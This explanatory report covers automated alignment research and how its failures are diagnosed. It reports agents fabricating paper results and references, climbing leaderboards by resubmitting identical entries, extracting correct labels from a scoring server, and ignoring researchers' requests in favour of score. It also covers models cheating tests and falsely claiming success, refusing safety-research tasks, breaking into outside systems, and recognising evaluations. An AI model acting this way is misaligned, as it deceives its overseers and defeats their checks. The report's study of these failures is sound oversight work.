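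A rerun can also start from the wrong state without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies matched one another every time, but at the higher of two failure rates they diverged from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every divergence. Testers should therefore compare an unchanged rerun with the original before they trust a changed one.

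This method is expensive for a whole research project. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 per run. At that rate, testing one suspected step with ten continuations from the halfway point, five with a change and five without, could cost $15,000, and someone would then have to judge ten papers. Often a much smaller rerun is enough. In the deception example, pointing the script at the right weights and scoring the model again would settle the question in minutes.

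*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes software that tests repairs with small reruns. It keeps a tool's earlier responses, changes one of them, and runs the agent with and without a proposed fix. For the weakest of five agents, automatic retries raised the success rate after a timeout to 100 per cent but hardly helped when a tool returned outdated data. Outdated data, like a silent bug, produces no error message to trigger a retry.

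### Testing an explanation on new tasks

A rerun explains one failure, but a developer also wants to know whether the agent will make the same mistake again. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests this. After a failure, a language model suggests which action was faulty or missing, what condition triggered the mistake, and how to correct it. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change the subject, data or file format, and runs the same agent on them. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling task might require it to query a database and save the answer.

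Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and scaffold, including some with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. They tested 119 explanations on sibling tasks. In 48 cases the mistake never recurred, and in 26 it recurred in fewer than two thirds of the tasks. Only 20 mistakes recurred often enough to count as a habit of the agent, and the other 25 had too few valid tasks to judge.

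A mistake that does not recur may still have caused the original failure, but it gives a developer little reason to redesign the agent. A team could therefore use AgentRx to find a suspect step and ProbeAgent's sibling tasks to decide whether the problem is general. However, ProbeAgent relies on a language model to judge whether two mistakes are the same, and building fair tests proved difficult. In 638 of 1,451 attempts to build a task, a reviewing model rejected a task that had passed the automatic checks, often because an agent could get credit through a shortcut.

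### Papers that do not match their experiments

Research agents usually hand over a paper, and a reader may not think to open the log. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined what such papers leave out. Three agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5), each carried out whole projects on 13 computer science topics, three times per topic, which produced 117 papers.

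An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code's an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave human submissions to the ICLR 2025 conference. When the three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and outputs, Claude Code's average fell to 4.60, Codex's from 4.93 to 4.51, and Kimi Code's from 4.24 to 3.38. Two of the researchers also inspected all 117 papers and their files. They judged that none was good enough for a leading conference, and identified three main problems.

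| Problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: the paper contradicts its code or outputs | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabrication: the paper has false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small for the question | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

A careful reader can often tell from the paper alone that an experiment was small. Finding a made-up result requires the output files, and finding an ablation that the agent planned but never ran requires the plan. Claude Code sometimes fabricated results after an experiment failed, which is especially damaging for diagnosis because the fabricated results hide the failure that needs explaining.

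The two sets of reviews also used different reviewers, so the fall in scores can't be attributed to the extra files alone. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison. An AI auditor looked for four methodological faults in automated research, such as choosing which results to report after seeing them all. It did little better than chance when given only the resulting paper, but much better on all four faults when also given the logs and code.

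When Zhang and colleagues repeated Codex's projects in eight fields on faster processors, its average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. They conclude that experimental design was the limit. The result is evidence that computing power is not the main bottleneck in projects of this size, but the comparison covered only one agent, and newer models may use the hardware better.

### Three automated alignment runs

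*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (August 2026) describes attempts by Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, to supervise research done by AI agents. In a typical run, four to six Claude agents work on an alignment task for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred findings, each with a hypothesis and a result. A program scores every submission on a held-out metric and posts the score to a leaderboard. The agents can read one another's work.

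The team prefers to inspect a run using check-ins, in which they copy an agent's conversation partway through and ask the copy what it is trying to do. A judge model then rates how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour match what the researcher wanted, from 0 (pure score-chasing) to 100. Because the agent could lie, the team uses low ratings mainly to find parts of the log to read more closely.

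The first case study was about teaching a model bundles of made-up concepts without making it less coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. The check-ins showed that one agent had ended its own run to copy a competitor, and another had stopped using the public test and worked directly against the held-out metric. A third had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise, and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row. If the scores of ten equally good submissions vary independently, the best score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. The metric was also no longer really held out, because every submission gave the agents information about it.

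In the second case study, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, then devised harder tests and used them to improve their methods. The team considered this by far the most successful of the three runs, and saw much the same behaviour when it repeated the run with one fewer agent. The team suspects the agents did better research because they had nothing more to gain from trying to raise the score. However, the work was difficult to check because the agents' reports filled up with private abbreviations and jargon. The team has seen this drift in all of its automated runs.

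The third task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers had absorbed Claude's opinions. A language model scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had worked out that the scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. When the researchers asked for better research, the agents continued to follow their original instruction to maximise the score. A repeat with Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 had much the same result. This is reward hacking, which Anthropic has also seen in its automated researchers. Assigning the conclusion in advance may have encouraged it here.

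The researcher dismissed the whole repeat run, but the check-ins showed that it included some real work. One agent that restarted with a fresh context began collecting data from a research forum, then went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place. This fits the suggestion that agents become locked into an approach partly because of what they have already done, though it is only one episode.

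The researcher had therefore judged one run too favourably and another too harshly. Three runs are too few to show how common such errors are, and nobody has established how often the check-ins are wrong. But the volume of work alone makes careful reading impractical. If each of 200 submissions took 22 minutes to check, about the average for one of Barke and colleagues' much simpler runs, checking a 16-hour run would take 73 hours.

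### How far to trust an AI diagnostician

AI systems will probably have to do most of this reading, and they may miss the same things as the agents they check. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

Shared blind spots greatly reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 20 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.8 per cent of faults (0.2³). But if half of each reviewer's misses are faults that none of these models can recognise, all three will miss just over 10 per cent, and adding more reviewers of the same kind will barely help.

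Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a diagnosis is right. Of the 13 models in Canale and Soulis's tests, GPT-6 Astra was the most likely to choose the same step as the majority of the others, but it ranked eighth at repairing runs. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. The models may share a blind spot, or those five failures may have needed more than one change.

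However, a model can find faults in work by the same model, as the evaluator did in the post-training study by Lim and colleagues. The AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations also raised most of the experts' objections.

An AI diagnostician is most useful when it produces evidence that does not depend on its own judgement. For example, a program can confirm that a number in a paper differs from the results file, and a rerun can confirm that a repair works. But these checks can't show whether a deception benchmark measures the right thing, or whether six failed approaches are too few to rule out a seventh, and asking a second model only adds another opinion. Zhang and colleagues found that both kinds of AI review gave agents credit for being honest about negative results, which human reviewers would not count as a strength.

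Someone also has to suspect a fault before looking for it. Most attribution benchmarks label the run as failed, but a research log has no such label. Canale and Soulis had four models watch the same runs as they unfolded, without knowing how they would end. GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair fell from 45.2 points to 30.6, while the other three models did about as well as before. These runs at least had a definite right answer, which open-ended research lacks.

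A team can estimate how many faults its diagnosticians miss by planting known faults in some logs and counting how many the diagnosticians find. But planted faults may differ from natural ones. In another collection that Xu and Gao examined, a classifier that read one step at a time located 65.7 per cent of planted faults but only 20.0 per cent of natural ones, whereas GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural ones. So teams would also need people to investigate a random sample of real runs, including some that appear to have succeeded.

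## Alignment experiments that a program can score

Some alignment experiments may need much less diagnosis. If a program can score every attempt and each attempt takes few resources, agents can try many methods and keep the best one without finding out why the others failed. Two studies Anthropic published in 2026 used this approach, and they are the strongest evidence against the claim that diagnosis is the bottleneck.

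### Weak-to-strong supervision

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision. Nobody can yet test directly how people would supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so researchers use a weak model in place of the human and have it train a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), at worst the strong model will only match its teacher, and ideally it will surpass the teacher despite the flawed training.

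Wen and colleagues used the task of judging which of two chat answers is better. A small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, labelled the training examples and got some of them wrong. A larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, then had to learn the task without seeing the correct labels. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the teacher's score, "achieved" is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 65 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 85 per cent. A strong model that reaches 70 per cent has recovered 5 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.25, and one that reaches 84 per cent has a PGR of 0.95. As the research group EleutherAI points out, a strong model that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would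 have a PGR of 0. With a 20-point gap, a two-point fluctuation in the strong model's accuracy would move the PGR by 0.1.

### Nine agents and two researchers

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model usage.

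If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they worked about 112 hours in total, a seventh of the agents' total. They also kept to existing methods, while the agents could invent their own. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an agent is better than a researcher hour for hour. But an agent's hour cost $22, so a laboratory could afford many of them.

Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for posting findings and a shared store for code. During development, Wen and colleagues tried giving agents a keyword search of the findings and a more elaborate search service. Copying every finding into each agent's workspace worked better, as agents could come across useful results they would not have known to search for. The findings included failures as well as successes, so the other eight agents could avoid repeating one agent's failed experiment even if nobody had explained why it failed.

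The agents also started from different, deliberately vague directions, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. When agents started without these directions, they soon converged on a few approaches but still reached almost three times the human score.

The agents did more than guess and check. They often tested an idea's main assumption with a small experiment before a full training run, and they used ablations to remove useless components. They did worse when the researchers imposed a fixed workflow. These observations come partly from informal development runs, and Wen and colleagues do not report a comparison between agents that could read training logs and agents that saw only scores. The study is good evidence that such a search can succeed without people diagnosing each failure, but weaker evidence that the agents could have succeeded without diagnosing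 any failures themselves.

The agents' best method also worked on two tasks they had not used to develop it. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code, still about double the human baseline. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues say it failed there because it relies heavily on the strong model's own untrained predictions, which are much less accurate on code.

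### Scores that rose for the wrong reason

Some agents raised the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.

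Another trick was to extract correct labels from the scoring server. An agent submitted its predictions, changed its answer to one test question and resubmitted them. If the PGR rose, the new answer was right. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries, but the tricks show that someone still has to find out why a winning method scored well, even if agents can ignore the reasons for most failures.

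### A method that gave no gain in production

The method that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4.0 was EM posterior, which gained half a point, a result within the noise floor. In the original experiment it had a PGR of 0.78, while the best method reached 0.97. Anthropic's announcement nevertheless calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. The technical report describes no production trial of the best method.

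EM posterior treats the teacher's labels as evidence that may be wrong. It measures the strong base model's own preference between the two answers, using several prompts and both answer orders. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example, combines the teacher's label with the strong model's preference using Bayes' rule, and trains the strong model on the corrected labels.

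Suppose the teacher labels answer A as better and is right 80 per cent of the time on such examples. If the base model gives A a 10 per cent chance of being better, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 31 per cent, and the label changes to B. If the base model gives A a 45 per cent chance, the combined probability is 77 per cent and the label stays the same. A base model whose probabilities are close to 50 per cent therefore corrects hardly any labels. Wen and colleagues think this happened in production.

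They suspect that their test understated the strength of the model's preferences by making it answer with a single letter. The model might have done better if it had reasoned first, or if they had compared the probabilities it gave to longer continuations. The method that failed on code offers some support, since it also depended on the base model's predictions and failed where those were poor. But this supports only the first half of the diagnosis, that the signal was weak, and doesn't show whether the test missed stronger preferences or the production examples were hard for the model to judge.

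Several explanations are still possible, and an ordinary experiment could test each of them.

| Possible explanation | A test that would help |
|---|---|
| The single-letter question hid the model's preferences | Let the model reason first, then check whether its preferences become stronger and more accurate |
| The production labels had few errors to correct | Corrupt a known share of the labels and see whether the method restores them |
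| The gain was real but too small to detect | Repeat the comparison with more seeds and a larger evaluation |
| The method suited only the original models and data | Try it on other small models and datasets |
| Someone introduced a bug when moving the method | Reproduce the original result with the production code |

Nobody appears to have published results from any of these tests. The first would take fairly little compute, because it needs no new training unless the preferences improve. Until someone runs it, the trial is weak evidence against the method and even weaker evidence about automated research in general.

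### Ten alignment failures

The August study applied trial and error to alignment failures themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours for each failure. Every attempt went through the same steps:

1. The agent reads a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, then chooses a method.
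2. It writes a short paper describing the method and why it should work. It cannot change this paper after seeing the result.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains a small target model for about half an hour.
5. A separate program scores the model and posts the result. The agent begins its next attempt in a new session, with a memory file of what it has tried.

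Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each. If a method closes 90, 40 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 47 per cent but the geometric mean is 33 per cent. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the others.

The table gives the best result for each failure, as Chen and colleagues first published them.

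| Failure | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its writing | 170 | 60% |
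| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

These figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy scores. But the top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also usually helped in Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues had used the held-out benchmarks to choose which methods to test further, so Petri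 is the more independent check.

The held-out benchmark for deception deliberately tested only lying under pressure, like the other deception benchmarks. It left out lying on request because that can have different causes. A good score therefore doesn't mean that the model has become honest in general.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours creating training data for a production-scale model, an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Its best dataset, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This result is more encouraging than the April trial's, but the agent had used the same kind of audit to choose among more than 50 attempts. Anthropic notes that the team did not test whether the improvement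 would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Experienced researchers who never saw a score

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents found a better method than the best human proposal for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the failures, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

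But the human researchers never saw how well their methods worked, so they could not find out why a method made the model worse at following instructions and fix it, while the agents could keep trying for up to two days. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison, and they suggest that agents should find promising methods for people to refine.

For deception, the best human and agent methods were very similar. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, which taught the model to correct false statements without contradicting everything it was told. A person might well have added something similar after watching a first version fail. So the result is good evidence that feedback is valuable, but it doesn't show that people are worse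 than agents at using it.

A lack of ideas does not seem to have limited the agents' results. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human proposals, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas for stopping jailbreaks made the search broader at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts.

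### When more attempts can replace an explanation

A simple calculation shows why cheap attempts reduce the value of diagnosis. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 2 per cent, 150 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of success. If diagnosing each failure doubles *p* to 4 per cent, 75 attempts give the same chance. If each attempt takes half an hour and five run at a time, diagnosis saves seven and a half hours of training, which may be less than the time the diagnosis takes. If each attempt takes a week, diagnosis saves 15 weeks. Chen and colleagues expect that harder alignment failures may appear only when agents work for days, which would make attempts much slower.

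The calculation also assumes that the score identifies a success. At a success rate of 2 per cent, 150 attempts produce three good methods on average. If noise makes 2 per cent of the others look equally good, there will be about three false successes as well, and someone will need a further test to tell the two groups apart.

More attempts don't help if the search leaves out the methods that work. Chen and colleagues tested this on sycophancy by restricting what the agents could do. Agents that could use only supervised fine-tuning, but with any data they wanted to create, closed only 4.5 per cent of the gap, although they proposed more methods than any other group. Allowing one more technique, which trains a model to stay close to the output of a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7 per cent. Unrestricted agents reached 26.4 per cent. There was only one run of each kind, but the differences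 are large. The post-training agents that Lim and colleagues studied in effect restricted themselves in the same way, since they almost never tried anything except fine-tuning.

The August agents were more flexible, at least when working on jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty. They began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation around the middle of the run, once the latter was scoring better. This may be because they started each attempt in a new session and could see other agents' results, which may have made them less likely to stick with their earlier work. Removing the shared forum lowered the score on sycophancy from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, but Chen and colleagues warn that repeated runs can differ by more than that.

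Even in this study, one result needs a diagnosis. For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues ranked the successful methods by benchmark score and audited four of them with Petri, where a lower score is safer.

| Place in the benchmark ranking | Deception audit | Prompt injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
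| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods at the top of the ranking did little or no better in the audit than those in the middle. Past that point, higher benchmark scores may not indicate greater safety, or the small models may already be about as safe as half an hour of training can make them. Or safety may keep improving steadily, with four methods too few to show it. Chen and colleagues have not run the experiments that would distinguish these explanations. The first explanation would call for better benchmarks, the second for larger models or longer training, and the third for testing more methods.

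### A change of title

Chen and colleagues published the study on 28 August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "Reliably" from the title and added "Well-characterized". They don't give a reason in the new version, but other changes also narrow the claims. They added "largely" to the abstract's claim that the methods preserve general capability, and they now describe the human proposals there as "one-shot".

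The most relevant change is that the benchmarks are no longer called objective. In the original version, scored tasks were described as comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revised sentence refers instead to benchmarks or evaluations that people specify in advance, which is more accurate because fallible people still have to choose the benchmarks. The original wording was a response to the warning by Bowkis and colleagues about undetected errors.

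### Evaluation design as the bottleneck

The August study supports Wen and colleagues' view that evaluation design is becoming the bottleneck. In one experiment, agents optimised for a single prompt injection benchmark and closed 71 per cent of the gap on it, but their winning method closed only 2 per cent on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third. The weakness was in the evaluation, since the agents had done what they were asked.

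In a week-long run on a larger model, GLM-4-32B, agents worked on ten safety problems at once. The top attempt scored 48.0, more than twice the winner's 21.6, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Every attempt that scored between the two failed the same check. The researchers had added the check in advance because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safer. Without the check, trial and error would have led them to select a less helpful model and report a larger improvement in safety.

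Good evaluations also take human work that is hard to see in the results. For each candidate benchmark, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 of a model's answers. They checked that the labels were correct and that bad answers reflected the behaviour in question rather than a misunderstanding of the test. This check is sensible, but it can easily miss a low rate of errors. If 5 per cent of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a reader of 25 random examples would have a 28 per cent chance of seeing none of them.

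Choosing what to measure is harder still. Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents can't use a score to decide which hypotheses to consider or what evidence would settle a question. An agent also has no score to optimise when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for it.

### Is noticing a bad metric a kind of diagnosis?

Diagnosis still matters if evaluation design is the real bottleneck, because the two overlap. A researcher does ordinary failure attribution when they discover that a faulty grader caused the flat score in the invented deception experiment, or when they investigate a suspiciously high score and find that the agent has extracted the test labels.

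Foreseeing a flaw is different from diagnosing one because there is no failed run to examine. The people who added the check on refusals had to imagine how a model could score well without becoming safer. Past diagnoses probably helped them, but the April team was also experienced and predicted none of its agents' tricks. Replacing a bad metric also takes skills that even a perfect diagnosis would not supply, such as writing realistic test questions.

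Agents can notice some flaws in a metric. Of the 1,601 methods in the August study, a monitor flagged 39 as cheating, and 26 of those were unchanged methods that agents resubmitted hoping for a luckier score. One agent described the scoring as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", and agents in the Arcadia runs reached a similar conclusion. They correctly diagnosed noise as the cause of the differences between scores, then used that diagnosis to climb the leaderboard.

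So an agent that is able to find a flaw may not be willing to report it. An agent told to raise a score has little reason to mention that the score is unreliable, and these studies do not show what the same agents would do if told to find faults in the evaluation.

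## Handing alignment research over when results have no reliable score

A benchmark can rank ways of making a small model less deceptive, but no program can score the judgement that a new, more capable model is safe to deploy. Anthropic gives two other examples of alignment work that is hard to supervise: finding ways for people to oversee systems more capable than themselves, and getting a model to reveal what it knows. If agents take over such work, developers will have to rely on diagnoses that nobody can quickly check.

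### The three-stage plan

Bowkis and colleagues sketch a plan similar to proposals by Carlsmith, Leike and others. Developers first build agents that can do empirical alignment work and confirm that these agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The agents then help build a safety case (an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use) for each new generation of agents. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, they take over main responsibility for the research.

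Every stage involves all four steps of diagnosis, but each depends on some more than others.

| Stage | What agents do | What people do | Most important diagnostic step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical work | Write code, run experiments, build evaluations | Set targets, interpret results, judge the overall risk | Getting experiments to run and attributing failures to causes |
| Safety cases for successors | Supply most of the evidence and assemble more of the argument | Check the argument and decide whether to deploy | Judging what a result does and does not show |
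| Taking over the research | Choose directions, invent metrics, assess their successors | Steer from a distance, much as a funding body does | Deciding when to drop or switch an approach |

Developers also have to judge a null result soundly before the first stage can begin, because confirming that the first agents are not scheming means looking for scheming and finding none.

After that, each generation of agents supplies evidence about the next. If each new generation is only slightly more capable than the last, the existing agents may be able to do the research needed to align it. But if each assessment has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, there is about a 40 per cent chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations (1 − 0.95¹⁰). After the first mistake, a scheming agent would be helping to assess its own successor, which would make later assessments less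 reliable.

### Misleading assessments without scheming

The plan is meant to produce what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. A developer needs this estimate to be both reassuring and calibrated. When a calibrated assessor gives models a 90 per cent chance of being safe, about nine in ten of them are safe.

The research may fail to find a way to align the next model, but then the developer at least knows about the problem. A misaligned agent could also sabotage an experiment in a way that looks like an ordinary failure. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and ask what could go wrong if the agents are not scheming and the research appears to succeed.

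They first distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts can check the result of a crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, and agree on whether it is right. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, although people do some of them well. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define what a bus looks like. The danger comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because people who train or check agents on these tasks will approve wrong answers.

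A safety assessment depends on at least two tasks of this kind. One is judging what a proxy, such as an honesty test, implies about a model's behaviour when the stakes are high. Another is combining pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose agents write ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model is not scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten could mislead in the same direction. A reader who treats them as independent will be much too confident, even if each paper describes its own uncertainty correctly.

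People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to remove only the errors that people notice. Agents may also make errors that no human colleague would, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, when the model could infer from the filename that it is being tested. Copies of the same model also share blind spots, and reviewers will have less time for each result as the volume of research grows. Eventually some arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

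So far the evidence for this is indirect. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of attempts. These figures show that agents make false claims under pressure, but they don't measure how often reviewers miss them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. A direct test would compare how often reviewers overlook errors in research by agents and in similar research by people.

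Developers may also trust agents' research less than human research. If they know that some of it is wrong but not which parts, they can give every paper less weight, so that 10,000 papers by agents change their minds only as much as 100 good papers by people would. The main problem would then be wasted work, not overconfidence. But how much less weight to give the papers depends on an error rate that is very hard to measure, and a company in a hurry to release a model has an incentive to make the reduction small.

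### An evaluation that finds no deception

Suppose an agent tests a new model for deception and finds none. The model may be honest, the test may be too weak to reveal deception, or a bug may have hidden it, for example by sending the questions to an older model.

We can use Bayes' rule to see how much these possibilities matter. In this invented example, the developer starts with a 20 per cent probability that the model is deceptive. The evaluation has a 70 per cent chance of being sound, a 20 per cent chance of being weak and a 10 per cent chance of containing a bug. A sound evaluation catches a deceptive model 90 per cent of the time, a weak one 10 per cent of the time, and one with the bug never does. None of them raises false alarms. The probability that a deceptive model passes is therefore:

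0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.35

After the evaluation finds nothing, the probability that the model is deceptive is:

0.2 × 0.35 / (0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8) = 0.08

A developer who assumed the evaluation was sound would calculate 2.4 per cent, less than a third of the true figure. The next table shows how further evidence changes the estimate.

| Evidence | Probability that the model is deceptive |
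|---|---|
| None yet | 20% |
| One evaluation finds nothing | 8.0% |
| One evaluation finds nothing, but does catch a model trained to deceive | 3.0% |
| Ten evaluations with unrelated flaws find nothing | 0.0007% |
| Ten evaluations that share any flaw find nothing | 4.1% |

In the last row, all ten evaluations use the same software and similar questions, so they are all sound, all weak or all affected by the bug. A developer who treated them as unrelated would underestimate the risk by a factor of several thousand. The table also shows that checking one evaluation on a model deliberately made deceptive is more useful than running nine more evaluations that may have the same flaw. This assumes that the planted deception is as hard to detect as real deception.

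Even a sound evaluation can miss rare behaviour. If *n* independent scenarios produce no deception, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 scenarios without deception, the model could still deceive people in about 1 per cent of similar scenarios.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports a null result that is hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. It found no sabotage by any of them.

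The models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. The institute had made its simulation more realistic, and models could not reliably distinguish ordinary tasks run inside it from real use. But when asked, they could distinguish alignment evaluations from harmless real use, apparently because of the tasks themselves. This shows that models can recognise the tests, but not that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result.

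Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5, also often refused certain safety research tasks because they were concerned about the research's direction. Refusing openly is not sabotage, but it leaves the developer with no evidence of how the model would have done the work.

In another case, the reassurance proved false. In 2026 Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added evaluations aimed at this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules.

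### Why false reassurance costs more in alignment

A null result can lead researchers to wrongly conclude that a method doesn't work or that a model has no problem. The first mistake has similar consequences in all machine learning research, but the second is much more serious in alignment.

| Mistaken conclusion | When making models more capable | When making models safe |
|---|---|---|
| "This method does not help" | The model misses an improvement | The model misses a safeguard |
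| "This model has no problem" | Users or benchmarks soon reveal poor performance | The model may behave well until it can do serious harm |

Carlsmith makes a similar comparison in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* A company can try again if an undetected error spoils a training run meant to make a model more capable, but it may not get another chance if the error is in a safety case.

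How certain a developer needs to be depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. If deploying a deceptive model would do 20 times as much harm as delaying the release, the developer should deploy only if the probability of deception is below 5 per cent. In the example above, someone who assumed that the evaluation was sound would put the probability at 2.4 per cent and deploy, while someone who allowed for weak tests and bugs would correctly put it at 8 per cent and wait. If deploying were only five times as harmful as delaying, both would deploy, and the wrong diagnosis would not change the decision.

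In other sciences, correcting a mistake slowly usually does little harm. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment researchers can't count on having as long to find out that they were wrong about a very capable system.

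This contrast is a matter of degree, because developers do get feedback from real use. Anthropic learned from its cybersecurity incidents much as an engineer learns from a failed part, and current models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning. The argument is strongest for future models that can hide their intentions and whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

### Will research output grow with capability?

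*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* questions whether more capable agents would produce enough useful research. It disputes what it calls the "big" claim about automated alignment, which is that alignment research is limited mainly by AI capabilities and so will speed up as models improve and the risks grow. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

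The paper replies that the main obstacle is structural barriers rather than a lack of intelligence, and that progress depends on building "institutional capacity". In an AI company, this broad term could cover having enough people to review results, giving safety researchers access to the largest models, and letting someone delay a release because of an ambiguous finding. A more capable agent does not automatically provide any of these.

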